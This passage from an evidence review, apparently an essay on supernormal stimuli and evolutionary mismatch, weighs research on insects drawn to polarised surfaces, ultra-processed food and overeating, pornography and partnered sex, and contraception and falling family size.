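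Sandoval-Granillo and colleagues looked for signs of escape at four places in western Mexico. They estimated exposure to artificial polarised light by counting cars in satellite images, from none in a nature reserve to 257 in a town. At each place they set out strongly and weakly polarising trays, with and without water, and recorded which dragonflies and damselflies perched, patrolled or fought there. They expected insects from the more exposed places to be less attracted to the artificial polarisers, but found no clear difference.

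The study offers three explanations. Selection may be weak, because an insect that visits a tray can leave and breed elsewhere. The most susceptible species may already have disappeared from the exposed places, or evolved to avoid such surfaces. Or the attraction may be fixed, and insects may use other cues, such as depth or smell, before they commit to a site. The study cannot separate these explanations because it had only one locality at each level of exposure, none of the four most common species occurred at all of them, and 130 of the 136 insects recorded were males, which don't lay eggs.

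The best evidence of change comes from moths and artificial light. Sandoval-Granillo and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Altermatt and Ebert, who found that moths from populations long exposed to city lighting were less likely to fly to light. This suggests that populations can lose a harmful response, but neither this study nor the other field studies described here show how many generations the change took.

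People can sometimes weaken a trap much faster by changing the object. Forgan and colleagues set out black trays of oil beside a Virginia river and painted white lines on some of them to break up the polarised reflection. Lines covering 2.2 per cent of the surface reduced the catch of long-legged flies, the most common family, by 58 per cent. Other water-breeding flies responded less predictably. When the lines covered 2.2 per cent of the surface, trays whose lines divided it into separate blocks caught fewer of these flies than trays whose lines did not. At 6.5 per cent, the divided trays caught more.

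## Does modern food mislead an appetite that once served fitness?

Barrett, a psychologist, extends Tinbergen's idea to humans because people produce their own supernormal stimuli, such as very sugary drinks and French fries, while other animals meet them mainly when experimenters build them. Food manufacturers can also keep changing a recipe until it sells. In Barrett's account, instincts that drew our ancestors' attention to necessities that were once rare now damage health. Barrett counts obesity among the results and recommends self-control as the remedy.

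This argument depends on several claims, and some could be true while others are false. The first is that modern food triggers appetite more strongly than natural food does, and the second is that people eat more as a result. The third is that this extra eating, rather than a lack of exercise, makes them fat. The last is that the appetite helped people reproduce in the past but hinders reproduction now.

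### Feeding trials

Most of the experiments concern ultra-processed foods, which are industrial products made largely from cheap ingredients extracted from other foods, plus additives. The term comes from NOVA, which classifies foods by the extent and purpose of their processing. Breakfast cereals, sweets and mass-produced bread count as ultra-processed.

Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, ran the first randomised trial of ultra-processed food. Ten men and ten women lived on a ward at the US National Institutes of Health for four weeks. They ate an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and an unprocessed one for the other two, in random order. The meals on both diets offered similar amounts of calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt. Staff served about twice as much food as each person needed and told everyone to eat as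 much or as little as they liked. People ate 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one, and they gained 0.9 kg on the first and lost 0.9 kg on the second.

Later results have been mixed. Nestle (2024) reports that Hamano and colleagues found an even larger difference, 813 kcal a day, and attributed it to less chewing. Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes (2026), in *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake*, point out that the Hamano trial had only nine participants. They also describe a 2025 trial by Preston and colleagues, in which men living at home ate about the same number of calories on both diets.

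*Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025) reports the UPDATE trial, in which 55 adults in England who were overweight or obese had food delivered to their homes. They ate an ultra-processed diet and a minimally processed one, both of which followed the UK's dietary guidelines, and could eat as much as they wanted. They lost weight on both diets, but about twice as much on the minimally processed one.

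| Trial | Participants | Time on each diet | Extra intake on ultra-processed diet | Weight change on ultra-processed diet | Weight change on comparison diet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues | 20 adults on a ward | 2 weeks | 508 kcal a day | +0.9 kg | −0.9 kg |
| Hamano and colleagues | 9 men in hospital | 1 week | 813 kcal a day | Gain | Smaller gain |
| Preston and colleagues | 43 men at home | 3 weeks | No significant difference | No significant change | Loss |
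| Dicken and colleagues | 55 adults at home | 8 weeks | 327 kcal a day (self-reported) | −1.05% | −2.06% |

Before the UPDATE trial, participants got about two thirds of their calories from ultra-processed food. They still lost weight on a diet that contained even more of it, so ultra-processed food does not always make people gain weight. The difference in weight loss between the diets was larger in the first eight weeks than in the second period, when people followed both diets less closely. Ten people dropped out while eating the minimally processed diet and none while eating the ultra-processed one. They may have preferred the taste of ultra-processed food or disliked the extra preparation, since participants rated the minimally processed diet lower on both flavour and convenience.

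Reviewers disagree about what the trials show. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*, a 2026 review, concludes that the trials are small and short but consistently show higher intake and weight on ultra-processed diets. Rutigliani and colleagues conclude that the trials do not establish that ultra-processed food causes obesity. In all four trials in the table, people's weight changed less favourably on the ultra-processed diet, which supports the first review on weight. The evidence on intake is less consistent.

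Rutigliani and colleagues also argue that the effect fades. In Hall's trial, intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 kcal a day, and they calculate that the gap between the diets would have closed within another two weeks. But intake on the unprocessed diet also fell, by about 8 kcal a day, although that trend was not statistically significant. If both trends had continued, the gap would have taken about three weeks to close. A straight line fitted to two weeks of meals is weak evidence about later months, and the difference was still 459 kcal a day in the final week.

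Trials lasting a year or more would settle this, but people find it hard to change their diets for that long. Rutigliani and colleagues describe a 12-month trial in which Macena and colleagues asked people with obesity to get no more than 5 per cent of their calories from ultra-processed food. These people cut their share from 21 per cent to about 14 per cent and lost about 2 per cent of their weight, compared with 1 per cent in a control group. Of all participants, 39 per cent dropped out.

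Processing may also affect more than how much people eat. Dolan (2026), in *Even when calories and nutrients match, ultraprocessed foods trigger a larger insulin surge*, reports a trial of two meals matched on a dozen nutritional measures. The ultra-processed meal produced a larger rise in insulin and a slower shift towards burning carbohydrate. These findings concern how the body handles a meal, so they are not evidence of a stronger appetite.

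### Intake or inactivity?

If people have become fatter mainly because they move less, the misleading drive is a tendency to save effort rather than an appetite for food. McGrosky, Luke and colleagues (2025), in *Energy expenditure and obesity across the economic spectrum*, compared 4,213 adults from 34 populations, from Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania to Norwegians. The team, whose senior researchers included the anthropologist Herman Pontzer, measured energy expenditure with doubly labelled water, which contains rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The rates at which these leave the body show how much carbon dioxide a person produces, and therefore how much energy the person uses.

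People in richer economies used more energy in total because they were bigger. After adjustment for body size, age and sex, total expenditure was about 6 per cent lower in the most developed populations than in the least developed. Most of this difference was in the energy the body uses at rest. Energy spent on activity did not differ significantly. The Hadza used about as much energy for their size as Americans and Norwegians did.

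Lower energy expenditure could explain only about a tenth of the rise in body fat that accompanies economic development. McGrosky and colleagues attribute most of the rest to higher energy intake. Trends over time are consistent with this. *Doubly labelled water assessment of energy expenditure*, a 2017 review, reports that the energy people spent on activity did not decline while obesity was rising.

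McGrosky and colleagues inferred intake from energy expenditure rather than measuring it, because people whose weight is steady must absorb about as much energy as they use. This doesn't show why some people absorb more than others. Physical activity might help to regulate hunger even if it doesn't raise total expenditure, or the body might absorb more energy from processed food because it is easier to digest. In 25 populations with dietary data, those that ate more ultra-processed food had more body fat, even after adjustment for economic development. But all the data are snapshots of different populations, so they can't establish a cause.

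National trends are less clear. Rutigliani and colleagues note that US obesity rose from about 12 to almost 35 per cent between 1980 and 2016, while the share of highly processed food in the diet stayed within a few percentage points of its 1988 level. They also found no significant association across countries between growth in sales of such food and growth in obesity. As they acknowledge, sales are a poor measure of what people eat. The total amount eaten can also rise while the share of highly processed food stays the same.

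### Is modern food a stronger stimulus?

Birds in the egg experiments chose between a dummy and an egg, whereas Hall's participants received one diet at a time and couldn't choose between the two. They rated the diets about equally pleasant. *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing*, a 2020 review, notes that the trial therefore did not confirm the common idea that people overeat ultra-processed food because it is unusually delicious.

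The result reverses when intake is measured by weight instead of calories. Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues (2025), in *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, reanalysed data on the solid food in Hall's meals. People ate 330 kcal a day more from the ultra-processed meals but 57 per cent more food by weight from the unprocessed ones. Every participant ate more unprocessed food by weight. This suggests that the extra calories may come from a failure of the signals that normally stop people eating, rather than from a stronger attraction to ultra-processed food.

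#### Fat, sugar and salt together

The reward explanation comes closest to Barrett's claim. Under this explanation, the pleasure of eating is a proxy for a food's energy value, and combinations of fat, sugar and salt produce more pleasure than the calories alone would. According to Brunstrom and colleagues, in earlier experiments, foods that mix fat and carbohydrate, such as croissants, were more rewarding than foods with the same calories mainly from fat, such as cheese, or mainly from carbohydrate, such as pretzels.

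They measured the mixture with a blend index:

blend index = 1 − |2x − 1|

Here x is carbohydrate's share of the combined energy from fat and carbohydrate. The index is 1 for an equal mixture and 0 for pure fat or pure carbohydrate. A dish with 300 kcal from carbohydrate and 100 from fat has an x of 0.75 and an index of 0.5. Ultra-processed lunches and dinners had an average index of 0.82, versus 0.74 for unprocessed lunches and 0.72 for unprocessed dinners. People tended to eat more calories at meals with a more equal mixture.

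A Brazilian *Position statement on nutrition therapy for overweight and obesity* (2022) says that high amounts of sugar and fat do not occur together in natural unprocessed foods. Human milk is an exception, since it gets roughly half its energy from fat and most of the rest from sugar. Brunstrom and colleagues also show, with references going back to the fourteenth century, that people mixed sources of fat and carbohydrate long before factories did. So if modern food exaggerates this combination, it differs from earlier food only in degree.

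#### Energy density

Another explanation is that people judge how many calories they have eaten by the bulk of their food. If they stop eating at a certain bulk, they will eat too many calories when the food has more calories per gram. Hall and colleagues matched the two diets for energy density only by counting drinks, which do little to make people feel full. Without drinks, the food in the ultra-processed diet had about 85 per cent more calories per gram than the food in the other diet.

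A second NIH trial varied the energy density of meals and the amount of hyperpalatable food, which combines fat, sugar, starch or salt in particularly rewarding ways. Hall (2024), in *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods*, presented interim results from 18 people who ate each of four diets for a week. The table describes the meals, and its energy density figures exclude drinks.

| Diet | Energy density (kcal per gram) | Calories from hyperpalatable foods | Extra intake compared with the next diet down |
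|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-processed, high in both | 1.95 | 74% | About 200 kcal a day |
| Ultra-processed, high density only | 1.90 | 56% | About 630 kcal a day |
| Ultra-processed, low in both | 1.01 | 55% | About 170 kcal a day |
| Minimally processed | 0.99 | 53% | – |

Only the middle difference, from energy density, was statistically significant. But energy density fell by almost half, while the share of hyperpalatable food fell only from 74 to 56 per cent, so any effect of reward was harder to detect. According to BiotechHunter's *Effect of Ultra-processed Versus Unprocessed Diets on Energy Metabolism*, a copy of the trial's registration, the study ended in August 2025 with 66 people enrolled, so the final figures may differ.

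Brunstrom and colleagues dispute the idea that people simply eat a fixed bulk of food. On the unprocessed diet, participants left pasta, steak and cream on their plates and ate large portions of vegetables. The researchers suggest that people were seeking vitamins and minerals, which in this diet came mainly from bulky fruit and vegetables. Fortified cereals and pancakes supply the same nutrients with many more calories. On this view, an appetite for micronutrients used to limit energy intake as a side effect, and fortification removed that limit.

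Their model combined the blend index with the share of energy from low-density foods, and it accounted for 88 per cent of the difference in intake from solid food. However, that share is calculated from what people ate, so some of the association is built into the measure. For example, someone who adds a steak to a plate of vegetables both eats more calories and gets a smaller share of them from vegetables. The analysis also provides no direct evidence that people can detect the micronutrients.

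#### Eating speed

The body could also use chewing and tasting as a proxy for the amount eaten. Soft food spends less time in the mouth, so a person may swallow more of it before feeling full. Hall's participants ate ultra-processed meals at about 48 kcal a minute and unprocessed ones at about 31.

Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025), in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, tested the effect of eating speed by giving 41 people two diets, both about 95 per cent ultra-processed, for two weeks each. The diets had the same energy density, but one used textures that people eat quickly and the other used textures that they eat slowly. Participants ate 369 kcal a day less on the slow diet, with no sign that the effect weakened over the two weeks. Body weight did not differ between the diets, though people lost 0.43 kg of fat on the slow one.

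The slow diet also contained more protein and less fat. Forde and colleagues found no evidence that these differences explained the result, but matching the diets more closely would have better isolated the effect of eating speed. Speed can't be the whole explanation, because Hall's interim results show large differences in intake without significant differences in eating rate.

#### Diluted protein

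The biologists Stephen Simpson and David Raubenheimer proposed that people keep eating until they have had enough protein. If protein made up a steady share of the diet, reaching that target would also provide a suitable amount of energy. Protein would then be a proxy for the whole diet, but cheap fat and starch would make it misleading.

Someone who eats 2,500 kcal a day, with 15.6 per cent of it from protein as in Hall's unprocessed diet, gets 390 kcal from protein. At 14 per cent, as in the ultra-processed diet, the same person would need 390 ÷ 0.14, or about 2,790 kcal, to get as much protein. Hall's participants did eat almost exactly the same amount of protein on both diets. Hall and colleagues estimated that eating more to make up for the lower share of protein could explain at most about half of the difference in calories, and wondered why people didn't choose foods with more protein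 instead.

These explanations are compatible, and a soft, dense food that combines fat and sugar could act in several of these ways at once. Only the reward explanation clearly involves an exaggerated cue. In the others, a signal such as fullness works much as it always did, but the person has eaten more calories by the time it arrives.

### Sweetness without calories

A diet drink made with a non-caloric sweetener can taste as sweet as a sugary one while providing almost no calories. It breaks the link between sweetness and energy, but it is an exaggerated cue only if it is also sweeter than natural foods.

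The appetite for sugar depends on more than taste. In 2020, Hwei-Ee Tan, Charles Zuker and colleagues gave mice a choice between sugar and an artificial sweetener. The mice drank both at first, but within two days they drank almost only the sugar. Mice that could not taste sweetness also learned to prefer sugar, because cells in the gut detect it and send signals to the brain. Mice have thus evolved a second check, which can correct a preference based on taste alone.

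In people, this correction seems incomplete. In a Dutch trial published in 2012, de Ruyter and colleagues gave 641 children a daily drink containing either sugar or sweeteners for 18 months, without telling them which. The children given sugar gained about 1 kg more. If the children given sweeteners had fully made up for the missing calories by eating more, the two groups would have gained the same amount. The sweeteners satisfied the taste for sweetness without supplying energy, but for well-fed children this was probably a benefit.

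### Did the appetite work well before?

Foragers provide the closest living comparison with older human diets, although they are modern people with their own histories. When the anthropologists Julia Berbesque and Frank Marlowe asked Hadza foragers to rank their foods, both men and women ranked honey first and tubers last. Honey provides about 3 kcal per gram, more than the average for the solid food in Hall's ultra-processed diet. Sweet, energy-dense food is therefore not new. The main change is how often people can get it. A Hadza forager may have to climb a tree and break into a bees' nest, while a shopper can buy such food every day with almost no effort.

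The Hadza are also lean. In McGrosky and colleagues' data, men in the most developed economies had about 12.5 percentage points more body fat than Hadza men, after adjusting for other factors. A strong liking for honey can evidently exist without obesity when honey is limited. But this does not show that the liking was an exact proxy for fitness, because a forager could still take too many risks for honey or neglect a more useful food.

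Hall's unprocessed diet also provides a rough test of whether appetite matches energy needs when the food is simpler. People on it lost almost a kilogram in two weeks. Some of that was probably water, and the loss may have been harmless, since many were overweight. Still, the result suggests that appetite does not always balance intake and expenditure precisely when people eat unprocessed food.

The Turkana of northern Kenya allow a more direct test of mismatch, because people with similar ancestry live in very different ways. Some still herd animals and eat mainly animal products, while others have moved to towns and cities. In a 2020 paper, Amanda Lea and colleagues compared more than 1,200 Turkana adults. Those in cities had worse cardiometabolic health (measures such as blood pressure, blood fats and body fat) than the herders, partly because they ate more refined carbohydrates. Rural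 Turkana who had given up herding differed little from the herders, so a modest change in lifestyle did not seem to be enough to harm health. Being born in a city was also associated with worse adult health.

The comparison meets many of Lloyd and colleagues' requirements for a mismatch claim, since it follows similar people in an old and a new environment. But it is observational, and people who move to cities may differ from those who stay. It also tests how the body copes with a new diet more than whether a drive has gone wrong, because a person could become ill on refined carbohydrates without any special craving for them.

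In 2025, Lea and colleagues reported signs of recent selection in Turkana genomes, with the strongest near a gene that helps the kidneys conserve water. They suggested that variants suited to a dry, meat-rich life may raise the risk of disease in cities. The Turkana's ancestral conditions therefore include the past several thousand years of desert herding as well as the much older savannah life in Barrett's account.

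### How large is the error?

Most people do not eat without limit, even when food is cheap and easy to get. A kilogram of body fat stores roughly 7,700 kcal, so someone who gains 10 kg of fat in ten years has stored an average of about 21 kcal a day, less than 1 per cent of a 2,500 kcal diet. The true increase in eating is larger, because a heavier body also uses more energy. Still, even an appetite that leads to obesity usually keeps intake quite close to expenditure.

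*Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis*, a 2022 reanalysis of Hall's meals, likewise argues that people are sensitive to the calories in energy-rich food rather than eating the same amount regardless. While the oystercatcher chooses a giant egg over its own, the human error is a small bias repeated at thousands of meals, and it varies a great deal between people who live near the same shops.

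### Obesity and number of children

Obesity harms health, but that alone does not mean it lowers fitness. It can disrupt ovulation, which gives some reason to expect fewer children. In a 2008 study of Dutch couples who were having trouble conceiving, van der Steeg and colleagues found that even among women who ovulated, the chance of pregnancy fell by about 4 per cent for each unit of body mass index above 29. Rutigliani and colleagues note that Preston's feeding trial was designed to test effects on men's reproductive and metabolic health, but a three-week diet can't show how many children the men will have.

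Studies of body weight and completed family size disagree. Finnish researchers led by Markus Jokela followed adolescents into adulthood and found that those who had been obese had fewer children. In 2010, Sean Byars and colleagues reported that heavier women in the Framingham Heart Study in Massachusetts tended to have slightly more children, and predicted that the next generation would be a little stouter as a result. The two studies measured weight at different ages, and pregnancy can cause lasting weight gain. Obesity can also affect whether someone finds a partner, so a difference in family size need not come from fertility.

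Even a clear link between obesity and smaller families would not show that an appetite for rich food reduces fitness overall. The same food supply that makes some people obese also prevents hunger, which can stop ovulation and kill children. McGrosky and colleagues found that people in industrialised populations are taller and have more lean tissue, and they attribute much of the extra energy in modern diets to healthy growth. A weaker appetite might prevent some obesity today, but it could have been harmful whenever food ran short.

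## Do pornography and contraception separate sexual desire from reproduction?

Pornography and contraception both let people satisfy sexual desire without conceiving a child. Pornography may act as an exaggerated sexual cue, if images on a screen arouse people more strongly than a partner does. Contraception breaks the link between sex and conception while leaving desire unchanged.

### Is pornography more arousing than a partner?

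*Is Internet Pornography Causing Sexual Dysfunctions?*, a 2016 review, argues that internet pornography is a supernormal stimulus. It cites findings that videos arouse people more than other pornography or fantasy, that new images arouse them more than familiar ones, and that they respond more to material they choose themselves than to preselected material. The supply of new scenes matters because of the Coolidge effect, the renewed sexual interest that males of many species show when they meet a new female. *The Great Porn Experiment V2.0* describes a 2012 talk, viewed more than 14 million times on YouTube, in which a speaker named Wilson argued that, because of this effect, pornography's endless novelty could spoil men's enjoyment of real relationships.

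None of these findings compares pornography with a partner. Showing that video produces a stronger response than fantasy only compares two substitutes with each other. A proper test would use the same instrument to measure the same people's responses to pornography and to a willing partner, then let them choose between the two when both took equal effort. Researchers do not appear to have published such a test. *Porn or Partner Arousal?* measured the two kinds of arousal separately in 309 people, but its hypotheses were about whether each kind predicted changes in relationships and sexual satisfaction over two months, not about which was stronger.

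Heavy use of pornography does not show that a person prefers it to a partner, because pornography is free, always available and carries no risk of rejection.

Prolactin is a hormone that rises after orgasm and may reflect satisfaction. In 2006 Stuart Brody and Tillmann Krüger reported that it rose about 400 per cent more after intercourse than after masturbation. But something can satisfy people less and still attract them more, so this result also leaves open whether pornography attracts people more than a partner does.

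### Exaggerated faces and bodies

Studies of single features come closer to Tinbergen's method, because they compare an altered feature with a natural one. In 1994 David Perrett and colleagues blended photographs of women's faces. People preferred a blend of the most attractive faces to a blend of the whole set, and they liked the attractive blend even more when the researchers exaggerated its differences from the average one. This resembles peak shift, because the favourite face differed from the average in the same ways as the attractive blend, but to a greater degree.

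Exaggerating other features makes them more attractive only up to a point. Piotr Sorokowski and Bogusław Pawłowski (2008) altered pictures of men and women to lengthen or shorten their legs without changing their height, then asked 218 people to rate the pictures. Legs about 5 per cent longer than average scored best, and much longer legs scored worse. In a cross-cultural study, James Doyle and Farid Pazhoohi found that people rated surgically enlarged breasts as more attractive than natural ones, whatever their size.

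These results fit the definition of a supernormal stimulus better than the evidence on pornography does, but people were rating pictures, and a higher rating may not mean stronger desire. Some of the preferred features also lie within the natural range, since many people have legs 5 per cent longer than average. And an exaggerated feature on a real person does not separate desire from reproduction, because a man who prefers a woman with enlarged breasts can still have children with her.

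### Does pornography replace partnered sex?

If people used pornography instead of having sex, it could reduce births even if it were no more arousing than a partner. The most detailed evidence comes from a diary study by Vaillancourt-Morel and colleagues, summarised in Goruk's *Torn about porn?*. Each night for 35 days, the members of 217 couples separately reported their pornography use, desire and sexual activity. About 80 per cent of the men and 48 per cent of the women used pornography at least once.

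On days when women used more pornography than usual, they and their partners felt more desire and the couple were more likely to have sex. On days when men used more than usual, the couple were less likely to have sex if the man's partner was a woman, and more likely if his partner was a man. None of these associations carried over to the next day, although one might expect a carry-over if pornography left people with less desire for their partners.

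The lower rate of sex on days when men used pornography could mean that pornography replaced sex or that a lack of sex led them to use pornography. PsyPost's *Study suggests pornography use is common for partnered individuals* reports that the researchers thought men might use pornography on days when their partners had little desire. A nightly survey can't show whether the pornography use or the lack of sex came first that day.

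Longer-term studies have the same difficulty. *Porn use and men's and women's sexual performance* surveyed a large sample three times. When a man's pornography use increased, his partner's sexual satisfaction tended to fall (β = −0.23, interval −0.32 to −0.13). A change in a woman's use had no clear association with her partner's satisfaction. Because the analysis compared people with themselves at other times, permanent differences between couples cannot explain the result. But a relationship that was already deteriorating could have caused both changes.

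Some evidence suggests that pornography use and low sexual satisfaction each contribute to the other. According to *The Potential Associations of Pornography Use with Sexual Dysfunctions*, a study of 1,052 Dutch adolescents and young adults found that pornography use predicted lower sexual satisfaction later, and that low satisfaction predicted more pornography use. In PsyPost's *Romantic partners who watch together report higher relationship quality*, the researcher Taylor Kohut proposes that a third factor, a difference in how often partners want sex, could both reduce their satisfaction and lead one of them to pornography.

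Experiments can establish what comes first, but they have tested only brief exposure. A 1989 study found that men rated their partners as less attractive and reported loving them less after looking at nude centrefolds. Dolan (2017), in *Study: Exposure to pornography doesn’t reduce attraction and love for romantic partners*, reports that three larger replications found neither effect. PsyPost's *Heterosexual men rate partners less favorably after pornography exposure* describes a newer experiment in which heterosexual men who watched a pornographic film clip rated their partners lower than those who watched an action or animated film. The experiment found no such effect in women or in other groups. An effect in one subgroup needs replicating, especially since the 1989 findings failed to replicate, and a lower rating on a questionnaire does not show that a couple will have less sex.

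AIBM's *Landscape of Pornography Use by Men in the United States 2026* (2026) found negative, neutral and positive correlates of men's use, but noted that most research had looked for negative ones. The published record may therefore exaggerate the harm.

#### The decline in sex

People in several countries have less sex than they used to, and pornography is an obvious possible cause. The fourth wave of Natsal, a large British survey of sexual behaviour, surveyed about 6,700 people between 2022 and 2024. LSHTM, which helped run the survey, reports in *Major shifts in sex lives of people in Britain* (2026) that adults under 45 had sex twice a month on average, compared with four times in 1990. Willmoth (2026), in *Scientists have been studying Britons’ sex lives for more than 30 years*, notes that the researchers attributed much of the decline to young people who had never had sex. Among people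 aged 16 to 24, the share who had never had sex rose from 18 to 38 per cent of women and from 18 to 28 per cent of men, according to CBS News' *Brits are having less sex, but watching a lot of porn* (2026).

The larger increase among women counts against pornography as the explanation, because men use it more. Researchers can't use Natsal to test this explanation over time, because its earlier waves had no questions about pornography. *Changes in, and factors associated with, frequency of sex in Britain*, a 2019 analysis of those waves, notes that the decline also seemed to coincide with the iPhone's arrival in 2007 and the 2008 recession.

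American data give less support to the idea that pornography reduces sex. *Declines in Sexual Frequency among American Adults, 1989–2014* reports that, in a sample of 26,620 people, adults had sex about nine fewer times a year in the early 2010s than in the late 1990s. HealthyWomen's *The Sex Recession* notes that the decline was especially large among people who did not watch pornography. Pornography is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, though it could still have reduced sex for some people, since those who watch it may have stronger sex drives to begin with.

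Other explanations for the decline in sex have better support. IFS's *The Sex Recession* reports that the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 living with a partner fell from 42 to 32 per cent between 2014 and 2024. The share of men aged 18 to 23 who had had casual sex in the past month fell from 38 to 24 per cent between 2007 and 2017, and Rutgers' *Study finds alcohol, video games and living with parents affect young men's casual sex behaviour* gives reduced drinking as the most important reason.

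There is even less evidence about whether pornography affects how many children people have. *Current global status of male reproductive health*, a 2024 review, suggests that birth rates could fall further if people keep having less sex, but it does not measure how many births pornography prevents. Michael Malcolm and George Naufal found that among about 1,500 young American men surveyed in the early 2000s, those who used more internet pornography were less likely to be married, but this may be because men who are single for other reasons use more of it.

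Studies of internet access partly avoid this problem, because people don't choose when broadband reaches their area. Melanie Guldi and Chris Herbst found that the spread of broadband reduced teenage births in the United States. Francesco Billari and colleagues found that it raised fertility among highly educated German women aged 25 to 45. Broadband brings information, dating sites and the chance to work from home as well as pornography, so these studies measure the combined effect of all of them.

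### Objections to the label

Many critics of the case against pornography object to the stronger claim that it is addictive. In 2014 David Ley, Nicole Prause and Peter Finn argued that the research did not support an addiction model. Some of the evidence comes from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. *The Impact of Negative Mood on Event-Related Potentials When Viewing Pornographic Pictures* found that neither the amount of pornography people used nor their symptoms of addiction explained how strongly their brains responded to pornographic pictures. It also cites a study by Prause and colleagues in which people who reported addictive use showed weaker responses than other people, but adds the caveat that those participants had fairly mild problems.

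Prause and James Pfaus (2015) also pooled data on 280 men. Those who watched more sexual films reported more arousal when shown films in the laboratory and more desire for sex with a partner. They did not report worse erections with a partner. These findings count against the idea that pornography dulls men's response to real partners, although men with stronger desire may watch more of it.

Evidence against pornography addiction does not rule out that pornography is a supernormal stimulus, since a gull chick can peck harder at a red rod than at a bill without being addicted to the rod. Compulsive use by some people would not show that pornography is more arousing than a partner, either. Pornography is plausibly a supernormal stimulus, but nobody seems to have tested it against the natural stimulus.

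Pornography can also separate sexual desire from reproduction. Even if it arouses someone less than a partner would, it can satisfy their desire for the evening without any chance of conceiving a child.

### How contraception severs the link

For a group of couples, the number of conceptions in a month is roughly:

conceptions = acts of intercourse × chance of conception per act

Allen Wilcox and colleagues estimated in 2001 that a single unprotected act of intercourse on a random day leads to pregnancy about 3 per cent of the time. The table applies this figure to 1,000 couples, using the British averages of four and two acts a month and assuming a contraceptive that prevents 99 per cent of conceptions.

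| Contraception | Acts per couple | Chance per act | Conceptions among 1,000 couples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3% | 120 |
| None | 2 | 3% | 60 |
| 99% effective | 4 | 0.03% | 1.2 |
| 99% effective | 2 | 0.03% | 0.6 |

Contraception reduces conceptions a hundredfold for the same amount of sex. Halving the amount of sex has a much smaller effect, and among couples who already use contraception it prevents less than one conception per 1,000 couples a month. Couples in the third row would need to have sex 400 times a month to conceive as often as those in the first, so a stronger sex drive can't make up for effective contraception.

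In 1993, Daniel Pérusse looked for this separation in men from Quebec. Men of higher social status did not have more children. But when Pérusse used their reported sexual activity to estimate how many conceptions they would have caused without contraception, the estimate rose strongly with status. If the men's reports were roughly accurate, status still brought them more sexual opportunities but no longer more children.

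Contraception separates sexual desire from reproduction only while couples use it, and they can stop when they want a child. It makes the number of births depend less on how much people want sex and more on how much they want children. This change is incomplete. Jonathan Bearak and colleagues estimated that 121 million pregnancies a year worldwide were unintended between 2015 and 2019, nearly half of all pregnancies.

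### Why sexual desire and care for children once sufficed

Before effective contraception, sexual desire and affection for children could largely sustain reproduction. Desire led to pregnancies, even though many sexual acts had no chance of causing one (as is also true in other primates), and affection led parents to feed and protect their babies. People didn't have to think about descendants, just as the hen doesn't have to when she answers distress calls.

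A separate wish for many descendants would have added little. Nancy Howell found that !Kung women, foragers in southern Africa, had an average of 4.7 children by the end of their reproductive lives. They nursed their babies frequently for years, which suppresses ovulation, and their births were nearly four years apart, so desire for sex was not the main limit on how many children they had. A woman who wanted ten children would still have had to carry, nurse and feed them, and having them faster could have endangered the ones she already had.

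When sex reliably led to babies and the mother's body largely determined their spacing, people who wanted children and people who didn't would have had similar numbers of them, so selection could do little to strengthen the desire for children. Contraception now lets people who don't want children have sex without having them, so wanting children has more effect on how many a person has.

This account is simplified, because people have long had some control over reproduction through abstinence, withdrawal, abortion and infanticide. A wish for children could therefore have affected family size in the past too, though less than it does now.

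### Why did families get smaller?

Modern contraception cannot have started the decline in family size, because fertility fell long before it existed. French couples began to limit their families in the eighteenth century. In England and Wales, the average fell from about five children per woman in the 1870s to about two in the 1930s, three decades before the contraceptive pill. Couples delayed marriage, abstained, used withdrawal or ended pregnancies. These methods were less reliable and less pleasant than the pill, but they worked well enough for people who wanted small families.

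The number of children people want also matters a great deal today. In 1994 Lant Pritchett found that how many children women said they wanted accounted for about 90 per cent of the differences in fertility between countries. But women may adjust their stated wishes to the children they already have, so this figure alone doesn't prove that wishes determine births.

Experiments that made contraception easier to get have had mixed effects on birth rates. In Matlab, Bangladesh, health workers brought contraceptives door to door in about half of 141 villages from 1977. Shareen Joshi and T. Paul Schultz found that fertility in those villages was about 15 per cent lower than in the others by 1982. More recently, Pascaline Dupas and colleagues found that three years of free contraception did not reduce the birth rate in a randomised trial with 14,545 households in rural Burkina Faso. Easier access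 probably makes the most difference where people already want fewer children than they are having.

Several other changes could explain why people want fewer:

- **Child survival.** When two in five children die, a couple needs an average of 3.3 births to have two survivors. When one in a hundred dies, about two births are enough. This can explain why people have fewer births, but not why many now have fewer than two surviving children.
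- **Schooling.** Una Osili and Bridget Long used Nigeria's introduction of free primary education to estimate that an extra year of schooling reduced the number of children a woman had before the age of 25 by 0.26. In California and Texas, however, Justin McCrary and Heather Royer found that small differences in schooling caused by school-entry dates had little effect on fertility.
- **Cost.** Quebec once paid parents up to 8,000 Canadian dollars after a birth. Kevin Milligan estimated that this raised fertility by 12 per cent on average and by 25 per cent among families eligible for the full amount. Some parents may only have had children earlier than they had planned.
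- **Status and imitation.** Brazilian soap operas of the 1970s and 1980s showed glamorous women with few children or none. Eliana La Ferrara and colleagues found that fertility was lower in areas that received the network's broadcasts.

These causes can reinforce one another. Where good jobs require long schooling, for example, children cost more to raise and women give up more income to have them. Contraception makes it much easier to act on a preference for a small family, but it doesn't explain why people want one.

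Having fewer children could still increase fitness if it gave those children advantages that led to more descendants in later generations. Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested this in 2012 with records of 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 and all their descendants up to 2009. Children from smaller families did better at school and earned more, and so did their own children. But people who had fewer children also had fewer descendants in later generations, so small families did involve a loss of fitness, at least over the generations the researchers could count.

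### Is selection acting on fertility now?

If genetic differences affect how many children people choose to have, natural selection can act on those differences in low-fertility populations. In 2023 Iain Mathieson and colleagues analysed data from about 786,000 people and identified 43 regions of the genome, each with a very small effect, associated with how many children people have or whether they have any. A Danish twin study by Hans-Peter Kohler and colleagues found that the genetic influence on family size varied with sex and generation, so a variant associated with large families in one period may not be in another.

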